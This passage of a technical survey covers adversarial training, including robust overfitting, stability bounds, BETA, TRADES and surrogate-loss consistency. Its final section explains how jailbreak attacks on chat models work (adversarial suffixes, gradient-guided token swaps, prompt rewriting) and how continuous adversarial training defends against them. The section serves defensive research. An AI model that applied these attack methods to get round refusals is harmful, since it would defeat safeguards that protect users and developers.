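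### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that reducing the robust loss on training images can lower robust accuracy on test images. In their CIFAR-10 run with $\epsilon=8/255$, they lowered the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, by contrast, a network that makes almost no errors on the training images typically misclassifies only about 4% of the test images.

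They found the same pattern on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
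| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In robust overfitting, the network still resists PGD on its training images, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting also doesn't require an especially strong attack. Tian trained a CIFAR-10 network against three-step PGD and tested it with the same attack, and its test error also began to rise after the first reduction of the learning rate.

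The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test accuracy inflates the reported accuracy, so Rice and colleagues also chose one using 1,000 images held out from the training set. For an 18-layer network, this checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

Early stopping also accounts for much of the progress that researchers had credited to newer methods. One of these is TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, plain PGD training reached 57.7% when Rice and colleagues used its best checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

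The network that performs best under attack on new images is one whose robust training loss is further from its minimum. This undermines the strong reading of the claim by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban even where the optimisation succeeds, because a procedure that found the exact minimum might produce a worse classifier than one that stopped halfway.

### Data, network size and training time

Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network. Cutout hides a random patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. For the last method they added 500,000 unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. The figures are for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$:

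| Method | Best robust accuracy | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

None of these did better at the end of training than early stopping. Extra images raised the best result by 6.5 points over the best checkpoint without them. With the extra images, accuracy fluctuated widely between epochs, and Rice and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the last two columns to this fluctuation.

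As Rice and colleagues widened a residual network, both its best and its final robust accuracy eventually improved, though a large gap between them remained at every width. Using more computation to train the same network for longer on the same images, however, reduced its robustness. Smoother learning-rate schedules lowered the peak robust accuracy and did not prevent the decline that followed.

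The best of these 2020 results, 59.8%, is 14 percentage points above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported under 20-step PGD. The two tests used different PGD settings, and AutoAttack would probably lower both figures.

### Does robustness need more data?

One explanation for the gap between training and test images is that robust classifiers need more examples than standard ones. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that they do for simple data models, including one with Gaussian noise.

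A linear classifier can need more training examples to resist attack than to classify unaltered inputs. Suppose each of 10,000 features equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5. The learner sets each weight to the average of label times feature over its training examples, and the adversary may shift every feature by 0.5. After one training example, the classifier misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of unaltered inputs but nearly all inputs under attack. After ten examples, it misclassifies fewer than 1% of inputs under attack.

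Every weight is 1 plus an error. On an unaltered input, the errors in thousands of weights mostly cancel out. But the adversary lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, where positive and negative errors both help the adversary. Averaging over more examples shrinks the individual errors.

Adversarial training seems to need more data on harder datasets. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) reports that Schmidt and colleagues found a much larger gap between training and test robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

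Kim and Kwon study the effect of sample size in a more general model. They let the learner choose any measurable function as its classifier. Because a hard limit on the perturbation can make the risk jump, they use a smooth cost instead, such as $(\text{distance}/\epsilon)^p$ with $p>1$, which they subtract from what the adversary gains. The loss is one minus the probability of the correct label. Let $\mathcal{R}_n$ be the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve on a sample of $n$ examples. Their first central limit theorem states that

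$$\sqrt{n}\,\big(\mathcal{R}_n-\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}_n]\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

in distribution. For large samples, the risk therefore varies from one sample to the next by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and four times as much data halves the variation. The theorem requires a related optimal-transport problem to have a unique solution, which Kim and Kwon prove for two classes under further conditions.

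The theorem compares $\mathcal{R}_n$ with its average over samples, which may differ from the risk on the whole distribution. A second theorem removes this possible bias, but only after adding random noise to the data, so it applies to the distribution with noise added, not the original.

They also bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the best classifier for the sample does on the full distribution than the best classifier overall. In $d\ge3$ dimensions, the expected excess risk is at most a constant times $n^{-1/d}$. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values per image and 50,000 training images, so $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996, and halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data. If the images varied in only 20 dimensions, halving it would still take about a million times as much data.

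Neural networks may need far fewer examples, because their architecture and training favour some functions over others. The theorems don't cover this, because they concern exact minimisers over all measurable classifiers. They don't involve gradient descent or training time, so they cannot explain why a network gets worse as training continues.

### Small changes in the data that grow during training

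Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, take training time into account. Their analysis compares two networks trained from the same starting point on datasets that differ in one of their $n$ examples. If the networks end up close together, no single example can have had much influence, so the loss on training data should be close to the loss on new data.

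If there is no adversary and the loss is smooth and convex, a small enough gradient step cannot push apart two runs whose training sets differ in one example, as long as both use the same example at that step. Only the example that differs can push them apart, and it comes up about once in $n$ steps. With an adversary, every step can. For example, if the robust loss is $|\theta|$ and the runs are at $0.001$ and $-0.001$, a step of size 0.1 on the same example takes them to $-0.099$ and $0.099$, which increases the distance between them from 0.002 to 0.198.

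Let $G$ bound the length of the gradients, $\eta$ be the step size and $T$ the number of steps. Each step can add up to $2\epsilon M\eta$ to the distance, where $2\epsilon M$ is the jump in the gradient that Liu and colleagues found. Xiao and colleagues add the error from stopping before the minimum and bound the expected excess loss on new data by

$$2\epsilon G M\,\eta T+\frac{2G^2\,\eta T}{n}+\frac{R^2}{\eta T}+G^2\eta ,$$

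where $R$ is the initial distance to the best parameters. Only the first term comes from the adversary. It grows with both the perturbation size and the length of training, while the third term shrinks as training continues, so the bound has a best time to stop. With $G=M=R=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and a fixed small step size, the bound is lowest at $\eta T\approx158$ without an adversary and at $\eta T\approx4$ with $\epsilon=0.03$.

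They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at a constant learning rate, with $\epsilon$ between 2/255 and 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster for larger $\epsilon$, which is consistent with the bound. They prove that averaging the weights over training halves their bound on the gap between training and test loss. If the inner problem is strongly concave, as in the penalised method of Sinha and colleagues, the robust loss is smooth and the extra term in the bound disappears.

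The bound needs strong assumptions. The version above requires a convex loss, and all versions require smoothness that ReLU networks lack. Xiao and colleagues also construct cases in which the two runs drift apart by at least order $\epsilon\,\eta\sqrt{T}$. These cases show that adversarial training can be this unstable, but not that it is for real networks.

### Altered images that become harder to learn

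Tian took a network partway through PGD training and used it to make adversarial versions of the training and test images. He then trained a fresh network in the ordinary way on the altered training images and tested it on the altered test images. He did not attack the fresh network, so its test error measures how hard it is to learn a rule from these altered images that generalises to new ones.

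The fresh network's test error was 4.13% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 6.06% on images altered using an untrained network, and 24.89% on images altered using a network at the end of 200 epochs of adversarial training, even though the adversary never changed a pixel by more than 8/255.

The timing matches that of robust overfitting. In repeated runs on CIFAR-10, the fresh network's error rose from 3.6% for altered images from epoch 80 to 27.68% for those from epoch 120. The thesis also reports 11.38% for epoch 80, from another experiment. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, both the rise and robust overfitting came earlier, and on MNIST neither occurred.

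Tian's explanation uses a quantity he calls local dispersion. Take an image $x$ with label $y$, add two independent bits of small random noise $\rho$ and $\rho'$, and let $Q$ be the attack that turns an image into its adversarial version. The local dispersion is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|Q(x+\rho,\,y)-Q(x+\rho',\,y)\big\|_2^2 .$$

For a two-class linear classifier, the $\ell_\infty$ attack adds the same perturbation to every image with the same label, so it does not move two noisy images with that label farther apart. For a network, a small change in the image may flip the sign of a pixel's gradient, and the attack then pushes that pixel to the opposite limit. This makes similar training and test images less similar, so learning one helps less with the other. On CIFAR-10, dispersion increased during adversarial training, roughly in step with the fresh network's error.

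Later in the thesis, Tian traces robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD, which can turn a tiny change in the gradient into a full-sized change in a pixel. He finds similar problems in a wider family of iterative attacks. In both his account and that of Xiao and colleagues, the problem comes from perturbations that change abruptly.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

A shortage of data explains why a robust network does worse on new images, but not, by itself, why its robust accuracy peaks and then falls. Training with the 500,000 extra images raised the peak, and Rice and colleagues no longer saw severe overfitting, which supports the data-shortage explanation. This result is harder to reconcile with the stability bound, whose adversarial term does not shrink as $n$ grows. But that term is only an upper limit, so the true instability could still fall with more data.

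The learning-rate schedule is a more serious problem for the stability account. In their main experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Their bound on the gap between training and test loss grows with the sum of the step sizes, and about 95% of that sum has accumulated by epoch 100. The bound therefore grows by only about 5% after that, even though this is when robust accuracy falls. The theory fits their constant-rate experiments better than it fits the schedule under which Rice and colleagues discovered this drop in accuracy.

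Faster deterioration at larger $\epsilon$ does not distinguish between these two explanations, because the stability bound grows with $\epsilon$ and the linear example also requires more training examples when the adversary is stronger.

Tian's fresh networks show that something about the altered images changes, since each one starts from random weights and trains without an adversary. He reports a correlation between the fresh networks' error and robust overfitting but leaves the cause open. Images that are harder to learn from could cause robust overfitting, but a network that has memorised its training images might also produce more erratic perturbations. When Tian strengthened the $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights during adversarial training, robust overfitting and the fresh networks' error both decreased, which is consistent with both explanations.

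Robust overfitting may have several causes. Tian notes that one earlier explanation is that the model fits examples with high adversarial loss, while another is that it fits those with low adversarial loss. Remedies based on such explanations typically reduce robust test error by only a few percentage points.

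## Whether the worst-case training loss is the right objective

Robust overfitting shows that a lower worst-case loss on the training images can come with more errors on new ones. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute this to the min-max problem itself. People want a network that makes few errors under attack, but adversarial training minimises the largest cross-entropy, and the perturbation that attains it need not cause an error. This objection is separate from the one about descent directions, because it would apply even if every attack found the exact maximum and every step lowered the robust loss.

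### An upper bound helps only the defender

Cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$ on every misclassified input, so the average cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is an upper bound on the error rate. If a defender reduces this bound to 0.05, the network misclassifies at most 5% of the inputs. But an attacker who raises the bound is not guaranteed to cause any errors.

Robey and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has a two-dimensional input and three labels. The labels' scores are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, and the first label is correct. The adversary may move the input $(0,-1)$ by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

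| Perturbation | Scores | Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1,\,0,\,0)$ | 0.576 | 0.551 | right |
| $(0,\,0.8)$ | $(0.2,\,0,\,0)$ | 0.379 | 0.970 | right |
| $(0.57,\,0.57)$ | $(0.43,\,-0.57,\,0.57)$ | 0.399 | 0.920 | wrong |

No permitted perturbation gives a higher cross-entropy than $(0,0.8)$. It raises the probability of each wrong label to 0.31, but the correct label remains the most probable. The diagonal perturbation lowers the correct label's probability slightly less, but it raises the probability of one wrong label to 0.45, so the model misclassifies the input.

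### How much a perfect cross-entropy attack can miss

Let $z_j$ be the score of label $j$ and $M_j=z_j-z_y$ its lead over the correct label $y$, which Robey and colleagues call the negative margin. The network errs when some rival has a positive lead. In terms of the leads, cross-entropy is

$$L=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{M_j}\Big).$$

Several wrong labels that score just below the correct one can therefore raise the loss more than a single wrong label that scores above it. This effect is limited because, with $K$ labels, the sum lies between $e^{M}$ and $(K-1)\,e^{M}$, where $M$ is the largest lead. So the largest lead at the cross-entropy maximum is at most $\ln(K-1)$ below the largest lead that any permitted perturbation can produce. In the example, the gap is 0.33 and the limit is 0.69.

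With ten labels, a perfect cross-entropy attack can miss an error only if no permitted perturbation gives a wrong label a logit lead of more than 2.20 over the correct one. With two labels the limit is zero, so the attack finds an error whenever one exists. Robey and colleagues write that the maximum loss can be arbitrarily large without the attack finding an error, but their example makes the loss large by increasing the number of labels. For ten labels, the cross-entropy of a correctly classified input is at most $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

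The limit also matters less for confident networks. If every score in the example were ten times larger, the leads would be too, and the cross-entropy maximum would move almost exactly to the diagonal and cause the error. However, confidence makes gradient attacks harder, because the gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes.

The paper's abstract claims that using cross-entropy "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". This is too strong. Let $\delta^*$ be a perturbation that produces the largest lead. If any permitted perturbation causes an error, $\delta^*$ does, so

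$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\ln 2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{\ln 2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where the robust error is the share of inputs on which some permitted perturbation causes a mistake. The right-hand side is the robust loss divided by $\ln 2$, so a low enough robust loss still limits the errors. The better argument for changing the attack is that the middle term gives a tighter bound.

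### Giving each player its own objective

Robey and colleagues propose training on $\delta^*$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\big[z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

The attacker chooses the permitted perturbation $\delta^*$ that maximises the lead of the highest-scoring wrong label over the correct one, and the defender minimises cross-entropy at the resulting input. If the largest lead is positive, $\delta^*$ causes an error, and if it is negative, no permitted perturbation does. This has been proved for any classifier, but it requires the exact maximum. The lead of a ReLU network, like its cross-entropy, has many local maxima, and finding the highest is still NP-hard in general.

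In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The game here is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker in the example prefers the diagonal perturbation even though it gives the defender a lower cross-entropy. The problem is therefore bilevel, which means that the defender's optimisation problem depends on the solution to the attacker's, and the two have different objectives.

With this change, the defender can no longer safely ignore how the adversary reacts to a change in $\theta$, a problem the paper does not discuss. In the min-max problem, Danskin's theorem lets the defender ignore the reaction because $\delta^*$ maximises the defender's own loss, which is flat at its peak. In the bilevel problem, $\delta^*$ maximises a different function, so the defender's loss need not be flat there. Suppose the attacker's best response to $\theta$ is $\delta=\theta$, and the defender's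 loss is $(\theta-2\delta)^2$. Substituting the response gives a loss of $\theta^2$, which has slope 1 at $\theta=0.5$. With $\delta$ held at 0.5, the slope is $-1$, so a descent step moves away from the minimum. The reaction does no harm if a small change in $\theta$ leaves $\delta^*$ where it is, for example because every pixel is firmly at its limit. In general, the convergence theorem of Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan does not carry over to the bilevel problem, but the online-learning argument of Gao and colleagues does, because it allows any attack.

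### The BETA algorithm

To find $\delta^*$, Robey and colleagues run one attack for each wrong label, a method they call BETA, for best targeted attack:

1. For each wrong label $j$, start from a random permitted perturbation $\delta_j$.
2. Take a gradient step on $\delta_j$ that raises the lead of label $j$, using a standard optimiser such as RMSprop.
3. Project $\delta_j$ back into the perturbation set, and repeat for $T$ steps.
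4. Return the perturbation whose label has the largest lead.

Training then takes an ordinary descent step on the cross-entropy at that perturbation. In the three-label example, the attack on the third label follows a constant gradient to the diagonal perturbation and finds the error.

The computation per parameter update grows with the number of labels. With ten labels and ten steps, an update takes 91 gradient computations, 90 for the attack and one for the parameters, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD. With a hundred labels, an update would take 991.

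BETA throws away all but one of these perturbations. A smoothed version keeps them all and weights the cross-entropy at each $\delta_j$ in proportion to $e^{\mu M_j}$, for some positive constant $\mu$. In the example two rivals tie, and each would get half the weight, so the parameter step would use both gradients. (The paper justifies the smoothing as a lower bound on the largest lead. The formula it derives, $\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\sum_{j\ne y} e^{\mu M_j}$, is an upper bound.)

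### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks with $\epsilon=8/255$. They compared BETA with PGD, TRADES and MART, a method that gives misclassified examples special treatment. The first number in each cell is the accuracy of the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, and the second is the accuracy at the end of training, both in per cent:

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
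|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 → 83.21 | 45.91 → 39.45 | 43.64 → 40.21 | 44.36 → 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 → 81.42 | 47.76 → 42.92 | 44.31 → 40.97 | 43.34 → 41.33 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 → 77.20 | 48.41 → 41.55 | 44.81 → 41.22 | 45.00 → 42.90 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 → 85.30 | 45.22 → 45.00 | 44.54 → 44.36 | 44.32 → 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 → 81.72 | 49.20 → 48.70 | 46.91 → 45.90 | 45.27 → 45.25 |

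They conclude that BETA eliminates robust overfitting. The size of the improvement depends on the attack used to measure it. The PGD-trained network loses 6.5 points of robust accuracy under 40-step PGD but only 1.7 under APGD. Although APGD is normally the stronger attack, it finds fewer errors than PGD in that network's final checkpoint. Robust accuracy cannot exceed the lowest figure that any attack gives. By that measure, the PGD-trained network falls from 43.6% to 39.5%, while the one trained with ten-step BETA falls from 44.3% to 44.1%, so robust overfitting nearly disappeared with BETA in these runs. With early stopping, however, ten-step BETA is less than a point better than PGD and slightly worse than MART, and it needs about eight times as many gradient computations as PGD. The results have no error bars and come from one dataset and one architecture.

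It is also doubtful that the mismatch between cross-entropy and errors causes robust overfitting. The mismatch can affect only training images whose worst-case cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$. Those should become rarer late in training, when the robust training loss is low and robust overfitting is at its worst. The explanation also implies that two-class problems should be free of robust overfitting, because with two labels the cross-entropy and the lead have the same maximisers. This would be easy to test. BETA also differs from PGD in that it starts nine attacks from random points and picks the best. Training against PGD with nine restarts would separate the effect of the restarts from that of maximising the lead, but the paper reports no such comparison.

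Independent replications seem scarce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats the formulation and results. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) offers some indirect support. It tests three other bilevel methods that allow separate losses for attacker and defender, and they generally do better than plain adversarial training and TRADES. But these methods also solve the problem differently, so the gain may not come from a better objective.

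BETA is more convincing as a way to measure robustness. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's, in about a fifth of the time. But targeted APGD, also with 30 steps, did as well or slightly better on all nine. Like BETA's, its loss compares the scores of particular wrong labels with that of the correct one, so the benefit seems to come from targeting individual labels. Huang, Xu and colleagues had already done this in 2015 with a linearised attack. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, switching APGD from cross-entropy to the targeted loss lowered accuracy by only about half a point.

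### TRADES

Five years earlier, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, had changed the objective for a different reason. They wanted to control how much ordinary accuracy a network gives up for robustness. They start from two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and a classifier that predicts the sign of a score $f(x)$. An input counts as a robust error either because the classifier gets it wrong without an attack, or because it gets it right but an adversary can push it across the decision boundary. So

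$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The two parts can conflict. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between neighbouring intervals of length $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows every change of label has no natural error, but an adversary can move any input into the next interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers $+1$ has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

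For a suitable surrogate $\phi$, such as the hinge loss $\phi(m)=\max(1-m,0)$, Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R_{\text{nat}}^*\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\,\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

Here $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust error, $R_{\text{nat}}^*$ is the lowest possible natural error, and $R_\phi$ is the average surrogate loss on unaltered inputs, with minimum $R_\phi^*$. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess loss into excess error, and for the hinge loss it is the identity. The last term is an upper bound on the boundary error. If a permitted $x'$ is on the other side of the boundary from $x$, then $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs, so their product is not positive and $\phi$ is at least 1.

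Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly exact for some distributions and classifiers. It was looser when they tested it on separating ones from threes in MNIST. The bound exceeded the robust error by 0.006 to 0.007, which they describe as very small, but the robust error itself was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

The training method, TRADES, drops $\psi^{-1}$ and extends the two terms to many labels:

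$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}\,D\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far an adversary can move the network's predicted probabilities $p_\theta$. In practice $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. The attack takes signed gradient steps that increase $D$ and projects after each one. It starts from a slightly noisy copy of $x$, because at $x$ itself the divergence and its gradient are both zero. The attack doesn't use the label, so one can also apply the second term to unlabelled images.

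TRADES is still a min-max problem, since the ordinary loss does not depend on $x'$ and can move inside the maximum. Its attack is no more reliable at finding errors than a cross-entropy attack. In the three-label example, the divergence peaks near $(0.75,\,0.28)$, where the rival label leads by only 0.03. The perturbation $(0.8,\,0)$, which leaves the answer correct, has a higher divergence than the diagonal perturbation that BETA finds.

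The weight $1/\lambda$ lets the user trade accuracy on unaltered images for robustness, as intended. The plain objective does not offer this choice. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3% to 81.7%. This does not show that TRADES is more robust overall, as PGD training with early stopping matched the best published TRADES result.

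### Does the lowest worst-case loss give the fewest errors?

A second mismatch arises even with two labels and a perfect attack. A loss is consistent if, when the learner may choose any function, driving the average loss to its minimum always drives the error rate to its minimum too. The logistic loss is consistent in ordinary classification. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) shows that under attack no convex loss meets a related condition for linear models. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier and colleagues, 2022) shows that no convex loss of the margin is consistent under attack.

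Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give a short proof that a classifier can have nearly the lowest possible worst-case logistic loss without having nearly the lowest possible worst-case error. Suppose both classes are uniformly distributed over the same ball, and the adversary can move any point in the ball to any other. The lowest achievable error is 50%, which a classifier gets by giving every input the same label. A classifier with a score of $0.01$ at the centre and $-0.01$ elsewhere has an error of 100%, because the adversary can always move an input to a point where the score has the wrong sign. Yet its worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693. Shrinking the scores towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

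They also prove exactly which losses avoid this. A loss $\phi$ that is continuous, non-increasing and tends to zero is adversarially consistent if and only if

$$\inf_{\alpha}\;\tfrac12\big[\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big]\;<\;\phi(0).$$

When both labels are equally likely, committing to one of them must give a lower expected loss than a score of zero. A convex loss cannot satisfy this, because its average at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value at zero. The $\rho$-margin loss can, because its average at $\rho$ and $-\rho$ is 0.5, while its value at zero is 1. This loss is 1 for scores on the wrong side, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of $\rho$, and stays there. But it is flat wherever the classifier is wrong, so misclassified examples contribute no gradient for gradient descent to use.

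Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, had concluded that no continuous loss is consistent under attack without assumptions about the distribution. Their result differs from Frank and Niles-Weed's because it covers restricted families of classifiers, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed allow every measurable function. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) shows that, for restricted families that include linear models and neural networks, the worst-case versions of convex losses have no useful bound of this kind that holds for all distributions.

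Convex losses may do better on real data than in the counterexample, which *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) calls "fairly atypical". If the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification stays consistent under attack exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. The best robust classifier is not unique in the counterexample, because always answering $+1$ and always answering $-1$ are equally good.

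Frank also bounds how fast the error falls as the loss falls. If some classifier resists every attack, the robust error is at most the robust loss divided by $\phi(0)$, which for the logistic loss is the $\ln 2$ bound above. If an optimal attack never leaves the two labels close to equally likely, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss. For instance, if one label always has a probability of at least 0.9 after the attack, the constant for the logistic loss is about 2.7, so an excess loss of 0.01 means at most about 2.7 percentage points of excess error.

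Consistency describes what happens as the loss approaches the lowest value any function can reach, and a trained network's loss may stay well above that value. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that a classifier with a lower surrogate loss need not make fewer errors, even when the loss is consistent. Suppose one network has a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.6 on every input, so no attack succeeds against it. A second network has 0.05 on 90% of inputs and 5 on the rest, where attacks succeed. The second network's average is 0.545, so it does better on the min-max objective.

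Gradient descent on adversarial examples could therefore solve the stated problem perfectly and still choose the less secure network. This objection does not affect the optimisation argument of Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who claimed only to minimise a worst-case loss. A very low average loss also still limits how often attacks can succeed. If the second network's average loss had been 0.05, attacks could have succeeded on at most 7% of inputs. On CIFAR-10 test images, the robust loss is far too high for such a guarantee to be useful, and the choice of loss can affect which errors remain.

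## Min-max training of language models

An attacker can change a pixel value by any small amount, but can change a language model's text input only by adding, removing or replacing whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Adversarial training for language models therefore either searches over strings, which is slow, or perturbs the numbers inside the model, which is fast but trains the model on inputs that no text could produce.

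### A search over strings

A language model with parameters $\theta$ assigns probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ to a response $y$ given a prompt $x$. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. One kind of jailbreak appends a suffix of tokens to the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes, so an attacker cannot try them all.

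Text also has no obvious counterpart to a small $\epsilon$. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve the meaning while replacing every word. For jailbreaks, even the prompt's meaning need not stay fixed. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the aim is to avoid harmful output whatever prompt elicits it. The perturbation set could then be all text.

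Gradients help less than they do with images. The model turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to these vectors, but a small step along the gradient leads to a vector that belongs to no token. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes attacks that use gradients only as approximations, to propose replacement tokens. If $g$ is the gradient at the embedding $e(v)$ of token $v$, swapping in token $w$ changes the loss by roughly $g\cdot(e(w)-e(v))$. This is the linear approximation of Shaham, Yamada and Negahban applied over a much longer distance, so the attack has to run the model on many candidates to see which work.

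This mostly weakens the condition that the attack comes close to the maximum. Danskin's theorem still applies to text, because a finite set of strings is compact. But an attack may return a string that has nearly the highest loss but is otherwise unlike the worst string, so its parameter gradient may be very different. Extending robustness from a few hundred training prompts to everything people might write is also harder than with images.

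The loss is also a worse proxy for mistakes. Training usually lowers the probability of one particular harmful answer, but there are countless others. Raising the probability of a refusal is safer. If a refusal has a probability above one half, each of its tokens also has a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so a model that always picks the most probable next token will refuse. A model that samples its answers may still produce something else almost half the time.

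### Training on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the search over strings with PGD on the embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, uses harmful requests $x$, each with a safe answer $y_s$ and a harmful answer $y_h$. Apart from constant weights and cut-offs that limit the two adversarial terms, it minimises

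$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_s\mid e(x)+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(y_h\mid e(x)+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

$$\text{with}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\text{ for every token }i}\;\log p_\theta(y_h\mid e(x)+\delta).$$

The last expectation covers ordinary requests with helpful answers. Without it, the model could do well by refusing everything. Each round of training goes as follows:

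1. Draw a batch with about seven ordinary requests for every harmful one.
2. Look up the embeddings of each harmful request, and take ten signed gradient steps on $\delta$ that make the harmful answer more likely, keeping every token's perturbation within $\epsilon$.
3. With $\delta$ fixed, take a gradient step on the parameters to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely at the perturbed embeddings, and to keep the ordinary answers likely.

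This is not quite a min-max problem, because the attacker maximises only the term with $y_h$, while the defender also optimises the term with $y_s$. As in the bilevel problem of Robey and colleagues, Danskin's theorem therefore doesn't justify ignoring how $\delta^*$ changes with the parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues mention attacking the safe answer as well, but leave it to future work.

The tests of the trained models used text, with three main attacks. GCG optimises a suffix, AutoDAN evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request. The table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, before and after CAT. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary answers out of ten, and the last column is the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

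| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100 → 100 |
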